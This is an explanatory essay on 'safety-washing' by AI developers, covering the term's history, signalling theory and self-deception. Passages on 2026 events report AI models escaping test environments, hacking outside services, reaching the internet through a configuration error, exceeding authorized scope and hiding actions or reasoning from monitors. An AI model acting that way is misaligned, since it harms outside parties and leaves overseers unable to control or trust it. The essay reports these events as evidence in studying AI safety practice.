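# Safety-washing and sincere but ineffective AI safety work

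## What safety-washing means and where the word came from

Safety-washing means making AI work, or an organization doing it, appear safer or more devoted to safety than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", an older term for companies' misleading environmental claims. Some people use "safety-washing" only for deliberate attempts to mislead, while others use it for any work presented as safety work that fails to make anything safer. They also disagree about what "safety" covers. Two people can therefore accept every fact in a company announcement and still disagree about whether it is safety-washing.

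### Basic terms

AI safety is work meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Some researchers include harms of every size, such as a chatbot helping with fraud or a medical program recommending the wrong dose. Others reserve the term for catastrophes, including human extinction, and a few say "existential safety" to make clear that they mean the most extreme of these. The related term "alignment" is narrower and means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.

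Capabilities are what an AI system can do, regardless of how it is used. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, gives the abilities to classify, estimate, reason, plan and write code as examples. Safety and capability are hard to separate. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes but is also more useful to criminals. The paper notes that training an assistant to please its users makes it less prone to toxic language but also smarter, since people like smart assistants. Researchers who want to credit safety work only with what it adds use the term "differential safety progress" for improvement in safety beyond what rising general capability would have brought anyway.

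Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of them publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic removed the policy's commitment to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place. Such frameworks are largely promises about future conduct, so outsiders can only partly judge them when they are published.

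### Greenwashing, the model for the word

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986. His target was the card in hotel bathrooms that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. A hotel whose guests comply has a smaller laundry bill, and Westerveld concluded that profit was often the real object. (Investopedia, which Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, quotes on the point, dates the term to the 1960s. The notices may go back that far, but the word does not.)

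The towel card is an odd founding example, because it probably does some good. Less laundry uses less water and energy, whatever the hotelier's motive. In *Safetywashing*, the post that introduced many AI researchers to the new word, Scholl (2022) guesses that the cards' net effect is mildly positive, and he is sure that people who earnestly care put up some of them. But he thinks hotels might care less about wasted water if water and power cost them less. Whether a hotel's concern would survive without that incentive is a test of its motive, and a hotel could fail that test even if its card saves water.

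Scholl's other example is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. He says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that present it as proof of the company's care for the environment. In a footnote, he says he would not be stunned if this claim were misleading, since it seems to come from a book, *The Corporate Planet*, whose title suggests hostility to oil companies. He confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist but only judged the spending figures plausible, so the gap between the two budgets, on which the accusation depends, is the least supported part of the story.

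If the figures are right, Chevron's advertisements mislead viewers even if nothing in them is false, and this pattern recurs in AI. The preserve exists and butterflies live in it, but viewers take this very small project as typical of what the company does.

People have since applied the suffix to other causes. Vaintrob's second model is "humanewashing", which means putting pictures of rustic farms and phrases like "humanely raised" on the packaging of meat and eggs from industrial farms. She quotes a food-marketing survey in which claims about animal welfare and naturalness made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. New packaging costs far less than a new way of farming, so companies are tempted to change only the packaging, and a company that wants to seem careful about AI faces a similar temptation.

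The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. An investigator can measure a factory's emissions or visit a chicken farm, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI developer's approach to safety is right, and experts with no stake in the company disagree about it. Accusations of safety-washing therefore tend to depend more than accusations of greenwashing on the accuser's own view, in this case of what would make AI safe.

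### From a forum post to a conference paper

Scholl published his short post on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write. He argued that alignment research was attracting more money, attention and people each year, and that as it grew, people would have more reason to misdescribe themselves or their projects as helpful to it. He wanted to give this behaviour a name because he thought that would make it easier to notice and therefore to avoid.

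Scholl thought that some safety-washing had already begun. His example, the first published one in AI, was a newly founded company that proposed to train AI models to operate every API in the world (an API is an interface through which one program controls another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As best he could reconstruct the argument, the work would involve collecting feedback about what people prefer, and people often wish that AI systems could act in the world more easily. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good to safety, but said that he had spoken to nobody at the company, knew only what was on its website, and might be missing something.

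People may have used the word informally before Scholl wrote his post. A commenter on the post, jacquesthibs, said it was a familiar term among people working on AI ethics in 2018, in conversations mostly on Twitter and perhaps on Slack. Scholl replied that he had searched LessWrong and Google for the word before writing and had not seen much. The 2018 date therefore rests on one person's memory. It is plausible, because critics of technology companies were already writing about "machinewashing" and "ethics washing" by 2018 and 2019, and "safety-washing" is a small variation on the second term. Google gave these critics a standard example in 2019, when it announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it nine days later.

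Lizka Vaintrob took the same step independently, explaining in a footnote that she noticed Scholl's post only after drafting her own. Her post, *Beware safety-washing*, appeared on 13 January 2023 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Her definition is broader than Scholl's, which was about people who exaggerate their contribution to alignment. It covers misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. Vaintrob writes that a company can do this by choosing whichever approach to safety suits its business, or by setting up a safety team, showing it to journalists and giving it little power. It can also talk about "safety" when it means other things the public wants from AI, such as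 freedom from bias. She also names four kinds of harm that safety-washing does, including creating a false sense of security.

Hendrycks did the most to bring the word into research. Under the name Dan H, he wrote the most upvoted comment on Scholl's post, recommending the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire he and his colleagues had devised. Researchers who claim that a paper lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe use the sheet to explain how and to give evidence that they are not merely advancing capabilities. Another commenter feared that the sheets would produce more safety-washing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

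A year later Hendrycks and his co-authors used the word in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, in a chapter on accidents and the organizations that cause them. They defined it as overstating or misrepresenting one's commitment to safety by exaggerating how well one's procedures, methods and evaluations work. In July 2024 Hendrycks was the senior author of a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the word for capability gains that pass as safety gains, and examined whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, let this happen. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, two years after the word was suggested on a forum.

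Others were meanwhile using the term for nearly the opposite complaint. In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where much of the discussion was about extreme risks from frontier models. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, accused the summit of safety-washing. It quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. Dobbe comes from safety engineering, which developed around nuclear power and aviation. On this view, software becomes unsafe when it grows too complex for anyone to vouch for it, harm arises from how a system interacts with people and other machines, and adjusting the model in a laboratory makes it only appear safe.

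Vaintrob and AlgoSoc's opinion piece make nearly opposite complaints. Vaintrob worries about a company that talks about bias because existential risk is too hard, whereas the opinion piece objects to governments and companies that talk about existential risk while documented harms go unchecked. Each complaint depends on a view of which harms matter most, and a reader who doesn't share that view will see an ordinary disagreement about priorities rather than deception.

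The word has stayed in use. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the site's later review of posts from 2022 that he had used it at least every week or two over the past year, though he could not tell whether he had picked it up from Scholl. Posts were still linking to Scholl's *Safetywashing* in March 2026, including one that attacked the use of AI model evaluations as a basis for regulation. In 2025 LessWrong users argued over whether "accidental safetywashing" is a coherent idea. An offshoot appeared in October of that year, when the commentator Liron Shapira accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", as quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Shapira granted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried about alignment, but complained that a worried company that builds AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for anybody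 to build it.

Much of the criticism in 2026 makes the charge without using the term "safety-washing". In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit where Hendrycks and many of his co-authors on the benchmark paper have worked, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Mint reported that the signatories, including two Nobel laureates, accused Anthropic of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it stepped back from earlier commitments. The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is documented, but whether Anthropic's reputation was undeserved is disputed.

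### Three uses

Writers apply the word "safety-washing" to a company's image, to the label on a piece of research, and to a benchmark. These are different accusations, and evidence for one may not support another.

In its oldest use, the term describes a developer that appears more committed to safety, or better at it, than it is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of an organization that publicizes its dedication to safety while very few of its researchers work on projects that improve it. To support this charge, a critic compares the company's public statements with its staffing, its budget and the power its safety team has when a launch date is at stake. The charge would hold even if the few safety staff did excellent research.

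With research, the complaint is about the label. In another example from Hendrycks and his co-authors, someone makes a model better at reasoning and announces that it now adheres better to human values, on the grounds that humans prefer correct reasoning. To judge that claim, a critic has to look at what the method does, not at the company's budget. Ren and colleagues describe three ways such labels come about. Companies want good publicity, especially when regulators are watching. Researchers applying for grants describe their work in terms that funders like. And work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to count as safety work by default, even if it would pass for an ordinary capabilities paper with another author list. In that last case, there may be no deception, because the researchers simply publish what they did and readers label it safety work out of habit.

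A benchmark can be called safety-washing when it is labeled a safety test but its scores mainly track general capability. Psychologists call the underlying mistake the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. If models improve on a "safety" test simply by becoming larger and more capable, a developer can report progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with general capability across dozens of models and found many such tests. One can establish this correlation without knowing what anyone intended. Its strength also varies from one property to another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes capability and safety improvements in agents as only partially correlated.

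Strictly, a benchmark of this kind only makes safety-washing possible, and someone still has to advertise the score. Ren and colleagues mostly keep to this distinction, describing benchmarks as "liable" to be used for safety-washing, but their wording varies. In the abstract, safety-washing happens where capability gains are "misrepresented" as safety gains, which requires someone to misrepresent them. In the introduction, it happens where techniques are "misconstrued" as safety research, which requires only a confused reader. Most of the later dispute over intention concerns this difference.

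"AI-washing" is a separate accusation. It means overstating how much AI there is in a product or what the AI can do, which a company could do while still being careful about safety. Mondaq's *AI-washing Legal Risk* describes, among other cases, services that companies sell as AI-powered while people quietly do much of the work.

### "40% safer": one announcement, four back-stories

A single announcement can prompt all three complaints. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is "40% safer", based on its own test, which uses a fixed set of risky requests. The old model gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests, and the new model gives harmful answers to 6%.

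A fall from 10% to 6% is correctly described as a fall of 40%. It is also a fall of four percentage points, or a rise of about 4.4% in the share of harmless answers, from 90% to 94%. The developer has chosen the largest of these figures. Going from "fewer harmful answers on our test" to "safer" is a bigger leap, because people outside the company may ask different questions from those on the test. The new model may also be more capable, making each harmful answer more useful to the person who wanted it. If harmful answers became twice as damaging while their rate fell from 10% to 6%, the expected damage per request would rise by a fifth (0.06 × 2 = 0.12, against 0.10).

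Real announcements come close to this one. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model yet when it launched in September 2026. On one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes had fallen from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4%. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. A reader who saw only the drop in misaligned outcomes would get a rosier picture than one who also saw the monitoring result.

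The invented announcement is compatible with at least four accounts of what went on inside the company.

- The knowing developer. Its staff have found that simple rewording gets harmful answers out of the new model, so they know that the test is weak, and they publish the figure because it will impress customers. What differs: the company does not believe its own claim.
- The self-persuaded developer. Its staff have seen the same results from rewording, but a launch depends on the figure, and they have talked themselves into thinking that those results do not matter. What differs: the company believes the claim because it wants to, against evidence it has.
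- The mistaken developer. It built the test with care, following the accepted practice of the time, and nobody had yet shown that rewording defeats it. What differs: the belief is false but reasonable, and the company would have made the same mistake with nothing to gain.
- The dual-purpose developer. The change does reduce harmful answers in ordinary use, and customers also like the new model better, so it sells. What differs: the safety benefit is real, and profit comes on top of it.

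The wording and figures are identical in all four, so a journalist with only the press release could not tell which company had written it. Commentators drew similar distinctions before the word "safety-washing" spread. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tools for training and comparing AI systems that must respect safety constraints. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat for its article *The limitations of AI safety tools* that it felt less like "ethics washing" than like "wishful thinking", which puts it closer to the self-persuaded developer than to the knowing one. A *Forbes* article that Vaintrob cites in a footnote sorts ethics-washers into four groups: the ignorant, well-meaning people who stretch the truth or slip up, those who spin the truth, and brazen liars. None of these groups fits the dual-purpose developer, whose claim to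 have made the model safer is true.

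## Deliberate signalling

Deliberate signalling means making a safety claim or gesture chiefly for its effect on an audience, while knowing that it is exaggerated. An example is the developer that advertises its model as "40% safer" although its staff know that rewording defeats the test. That knowledge distinguishes the case, since nearly every press release aims at an effect and many people overstate their work without noticing. Even those who reserve the word "safety-washing" for attempts to mislead would use it here.

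### Lies, selective truths and bullshit

A developer can knowingly mislead people without saying anything false. Its spokesman would be lying if he told reporters that staff had found no way around the company's test. He could instead tell them only a selective truth, that harmful answers on the test fell from 10% to 6%, and leave them to conclude that the model is hard to misuse. A journalist who checked this claim would find it accurate, and would have to know about the rewording results to see what was missing.

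Both liars and people who tell selective truths have to keep track of the facts in order to hide them. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005) defines bullshit, by contrast, as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. One of its examples is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of America's founders. He wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot and isn't trying to deceive anyone about history. He would say something else if it worked better.

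An AI developer's marketing department might try several phrases on a focus group, find that "40% safer" does best, and attach it to a number from the evaluation team without asking what the team had tested. The claim could even be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is objectionable because of how it was made. Bullshit can also be carefully made. He finds classic examples in advertising and public relations, where people work hard to get every word right. Readers of the announcement believe that the company is reporting a finding, but it chose the phrase for its appeal.

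Bullshit fits the definition of deliberate signalling a little awkwardly, because the marketers don't know that the model is less safe than they say. But "40% safer" implies that somebody has checked, and they know they haven't. They are knowingly overstating their evidence, which seems close enough to count as deliberate signalling.

Frankfurt considers bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying, because people who say whatever suits them can lose the habit of paying attention to how things are. An AI developer that makes safety claims without checking whether they are true may have no test results for its engineers to act on, whereas one that lies about its test still has the real results and its engineers can act on them.

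### When a signal is informative

Customers, investors and regulators mostly cannot see a developer's motives, so they look at what it does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives economists' standard account of when this works. It starts with an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has.

In his numerical example, workers in one group each produce 1 and workers in the other each produce 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, counting effort and unpleasantness as well as money. The employer believes that anyone with at least *y\** of education is one of the more productive workers, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Workers then choose either no education or exactly *y\**, because any other amount costs more without raising their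 pay.

- A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so stays away if *y\** is greater than 1.
- A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so attends if *y\** is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief turns out to be right, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything. The sorting works because education costs the less productive workers more. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

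The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose that half of them are careful and half careless, and that a developer earns 10 if its audience believes it is careful and 4 if the audience believes it is careless. (All of these payoffs are invented.) Publishing a safety pledge costs either kind of developer 1, for lawyers and publicity. Delaying a release for three months of outside testing costs a careful developer 2, since it would have done most of the tests anyway and would hate to release a dangerous model. The same delay costs a careless developer 8, because it has to fix faults it would otherwise have ignored.

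| Act | Careful developer's payoff if believed careful | Careless developer's payoff if believed careful | Either developer's payoff if believed careless, without the act | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pledge | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 | Both |
| Delayed release | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 | Only the careful |

If every developer pledges, the audience cannot tell which ones are careless. It treats each as average, which is worth 7, and each keeps 6 after paying for the pledge. They would all be better off if nobody pledged, but none can stop alone, because the audience would take its silence for carelessness and its earnings would fall to 4. The delay does separate the two kinds of developer, but it would not if it cost them both 2, because the careless would then delay too.

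A pledge can become informative if someone enforces it. Suppose a developer that breaks its pledge loses 20 if an inspector catches it. A careless developer gains 5 by pledging (9 instead of 4), so it will stop pledging once its chance of getting caught is above one in four. A careful developer keeps its pledge, so it doesn't risk the penalty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls such commitments "tying hands" in a brief on how governments and AI companies can show their intentions. The brief also lists sunk costs, such as money spent on testing facilities; costs paid in instalments, such as continuing verification; and costs that a company can recover over time, as it might with a more interpretable model. The brief warns that companies may assess these costs differently from governments, which makes the signals easy to misread.

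AI developers also differ from Spence's job seekers in that they can build a reputation for honest reporting. Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to do this, but a developer announces new models every few months, and customers who find that it misled them can discount what it says next time. However, a weak safety test may go unnoticed for years if nobody exploits it.

### Sincere signals

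Signalling in Spence's theory does not imply insincerity, although the word suggests it in everyday speech. Spence writes that an applicant "need not think of himself as signaling" when he goes to college. Similarly, a developer that delays a model because it is worried about the model gives outsiders the same information whether or not it has thought about its image.

A developer may well have thought about how its safety work looks to others, and that need not count against it. If nobody can tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one loses customers to rivals that spend less on testing, so it needs people to see its care if it is to keep paying for it.

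Philosophers have had a similar argument about individuals. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke criticize people who use moral talk to impress others with how good they are. In *Virtue signalling is virtuous*, Neil Levy replies that a person can sincerely hold a moral view and also want credit for it, and that public displays of the view usefully give others evidence of how many people hold it and how confidently. Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, answer that virtue signalling helps public debate only insofar as it is also "norm signaling", a more general phenomenon.

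This objection has some force when applied to AI. A developer can tell people about a standard by saying "nobody should release a model like this without outside tests", without claiming to be the responsible company. Boasting adds nothing to the debate over what the standard should be. But customers and regulators also want to know which developers meet the standard, so they need information about particular companies. Levy's defence therefore seems stronger for companies than for people arguing about morals, provided that a careless company would not copy the signal.

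### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

In 2026, several developers took steps more expensive than publishing a pledge. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

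The pause probably did set OpenAI back, but a careless company might have done the same. A company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers faces possible lawsuits, and it needs to secure its own systems however little it cares about safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said that its safeguards "must stay ahead" of the risks from more capable models. If the pause was part of a broader tightening, it is better evidence of care than an emergency repair would be, but the timing makes it hard to tell which it was.

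A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The repairs suggest that the pause was not purely for show, though the evidence for them comes mostly from OpenAI. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training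 after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified the fixes.

Security and legal exposure explain much of this. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, any of which could file a complaint. Legal penalties are meant to make carelessness expensive, but they also push careful and careless companies towards the same behaviour, so the better the law works, the less outsiders can infer about a company's motives from a pause.

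Anthropic's case is similar. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. What the company gave up by pausing them depends on how much of its training used those environments and whether other work could fill the gap, both of which are hard to judge from outside.

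Withholding a model comes closer to the delayed release in the invented example. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned during the delay. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in safety might also have held the model back as a faulty product.

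That explanation works less well for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company concluded that Mythos was too good at hacking for a broad release, and gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic withheld the model because of a skill that many customers would have paid for. It gained publicity for building such a model and avoided blame for any attacks carried out with it. But withholding it would have been a greater sacrifice for a developer that did not care about safety, since that developer would place no value on preventing attacks. Of these acts, withholding Mythos is probably the best evidence of concern for safety.

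A share sale can make a delay less reliable evidence that a developer is careful. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* mentioned reports that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares in the fourth quarter. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that when journalists asked in September what the companies stood to gain from their warnings about AI, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the recent training pause. An honest company would give the same answer. But if investors pay more for caution, careless developers have more reason to imitate it. If looking careful were worth 14 instead of 10 in the example above, a careless developer that delayed would lose 8 from the delay and be left with 6, more than the 4 it would get without delaying. About a quarter of careless developers would then delay, and an audience that saw a delay could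 be only 80% confident that the developer was careful, instead of certain.

### What would prove intent

What a company gave up for safety can make deliberate signalling seem more or less likely, but proving it requires evidence of what the speaker believed at the time. In the "40% safer" case, an email giving the rewording results to the person who approved the announcement would be enough, if it was sent before the announcement went out. The same results in an engineer's folder would show only that somebody at the company knew.

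The tobacco industry left evidence of this sort. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the company's chief executive told a congressional subcommittee under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Leaks and lawsuits made the memo and millions of other pages public, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major manufacturers had defrauded the public for decades. The memo and the testimony came from different men 31 years apart, so they alone would not show that the chief executive was lying. The case against the industry was strong because so many documents existed from the years between.

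No comparable evidence about a safety claim appears to have come out of an AI developer. Critics have mostly published inferences from outside the companies. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, for example, argues partly from Anthropic's safety policy, which she thinks dwelt on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary chatbot errors. That emphasis could equally reflect a sincere view about which harms matter most. A critique on the EA Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities, and then released models that did. Even if this is right, the leaders may have been sincere at the time and later changed their minds.

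In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three told the Wall Street Journal they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. If their account is true, OpenAI treated critics badly, but that would not establish that the company knew a particular safety claim was false when it made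 it.

The closest published document may be an email about openness that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent to Elon Musk in January 2016. OpenAI released it in March 2024, during its dispute with Musk. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. In this exchange, OpenAI's founders weighed a principle's effect on an audience, while the public took "open" as a lasting commitment. But OpenAI was publishing much of its research at the time, so it was then doing what it said.

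## Self-deception and motivated reasoning

People can also mislead others unintentionally if they believe the misleading claim themselves. The self-persuaded developer's staff, who have explained away the rewording results, sincerely tell customers that the model is 40% safer, and a search of their emails might find no evidence that they lied.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It can lead to self-deception, which means holding a false belief because one wants it to be true, despite having evidence against it. It can also lead to a true belief, because the conclusion someone wants is sometimes correct. Showing that a developer's staff reasoned in a biased way is therefore a reason to check their safety claim, but it doesn't refute the claim.

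### How a wanted conclusion comes to look reasonable

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that a directional goal affects which facts and rules come to mind. People then build a case they think would persuade a neutral observer, without noticing that they have used only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have argued the opposite.

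People can't believe whatever they want, because they need a case that looks reasonable. In one experiment Kunda describes, researchers led extraverts and introverts to think that one trait or the other was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts. In another, people who had come to think well of introversion were quicker to remember times they had been introverted. On this account, staff whose model had just helped someone shut down a power grid would struggle to persuade themselves that it was safe. They could do so much more easily if the evidence were mixed test results.

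Kunda begins with the main objection, that the same findings might be explained without a motive. An engineer who has seen ten safeguards work may expect the eleventh to work whether or not a launch depends on it. Part of Kunda's reply rests on experiments in which people argue for something they don't believe and then move towards it. She says their opinions shift only when they feel they chose freely to make the argument, which is hard to explain without a wish to justify oneself. But in 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues reported the results of repeating this kind of experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 5,000 participants. People's opinions moved towards the essays they had written, but free choice made no significant difference. That weakens this part of Kunda's reply, though her memory experiments don't depend on it.

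### Self-deception without an inner liar

Ordinary deception takes a deceiver who knows the truth and a victim who doesn't. If self-deception worked the same way, one person would have to play both parts, and it is hard to see how he could fall for a trick he knew he was playing. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, calls this model "fundamentally misguided". In its place he offers conditions that are enough to make someone self-deceived and that involve no inner liar. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, lists the original four, which the self-persuaded developer meets:

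- The belief is false. The model is not 40% safer in any sense that matters to customers.
- The staff treat the evidence in a biased way because of what they want.
- This treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way, without some freak chain of events.
- The evidence they have supports the opposite belief better.

Mele does not consider the fourth condition necessary. Staff who never tried rewording because they dreaded the result might have only favourable evidence. Mele would still call them self-deceived, though stricter philosophers would not.

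He describes several ways a desire can bias a person's beliefs, and all of them could occur at the developer. The staff might explain away bad results ("real customers don't write like that") or even read them as good news, reasoning that attackers now have to bother with rewording. They might keep returning to the chart with the falling line, or order five more tests of the old kind and none of the new kind.

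Mele borrows a theory from psychologists to explain why people can deceive themselves without planning to. People test an idea until they are confident enough to stop, and the confidence they require depends on how much each possible mistake would hurt them. If wrongly calling a model unsafe would delay its launch by six months, and wrongly calling it safe would do the staff little harm, they will need less evidence to conclude that it is safe than that it is unsafe.

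Many philosophers think Mele's four conditions leave out an inner tension that is essential to self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her marks and hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss them. She behaves as if she knows the truth. Mele answers that suspecting the truth would explain her behaviour equally well. In 2012 he nevertheless added two optional conditions to satisfy critics: the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance the belief is false, and wrongly thinks that sound critical reasoning led to it.

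### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own story doesn't give himself away by looking nervous, and he avoids the mental effort of lying. He may also face milder retaliation if others find out that the story is false.

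The main objection is that liars rarely need the help of self-deception. *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011) points out that, according to the available research, people are poor at detecting lies. Other critics, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add that a simple disregard for the truth, close to what Frankfurt calls bullshit, would work as well and would let the speaker keep an accurate picture of the world. There is also some evidence that people who deceive themselves a lot seem less trustworthy to others, the opposite of what the theory requires.

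For AI developers, the milder retaliation may matter most. Judges and journalists can read a company's internal documents, and employees who believed what they said will not have written a memo like the one that embarrassed Brown & Williamson. Sincerity would protect a company even if self-deception had no evolutionary purpose.

### What happens to people with a stake

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, published in 1995 by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, reports an experiment on self-serving judgments of fairness. In each pair of participants, one played an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the driver being sued. Both read the same papers from the lawsuit. Before bargaining, they wrote down what they considered a fair settlement and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. When participants learned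 their roles before reading the papers, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen while they were reading.

Later work supports the idea that having a side changes what people believe. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their side, even when they could earn money for accuracy, and hearing the other side's arguments did not bring the two sides' beliefs closer together.

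Conflicts of interest may affect professionals similarly. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested related ideas in three experiments, only one of which involved auditors. In that experiment, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Those who imagined working for the company in question approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly. The auditors may also have been on their guard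 against bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The other two experiments looked at private beliefs, using paid volunteers recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, which was supposed to be as impartial as possible. An agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had reached. On average, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

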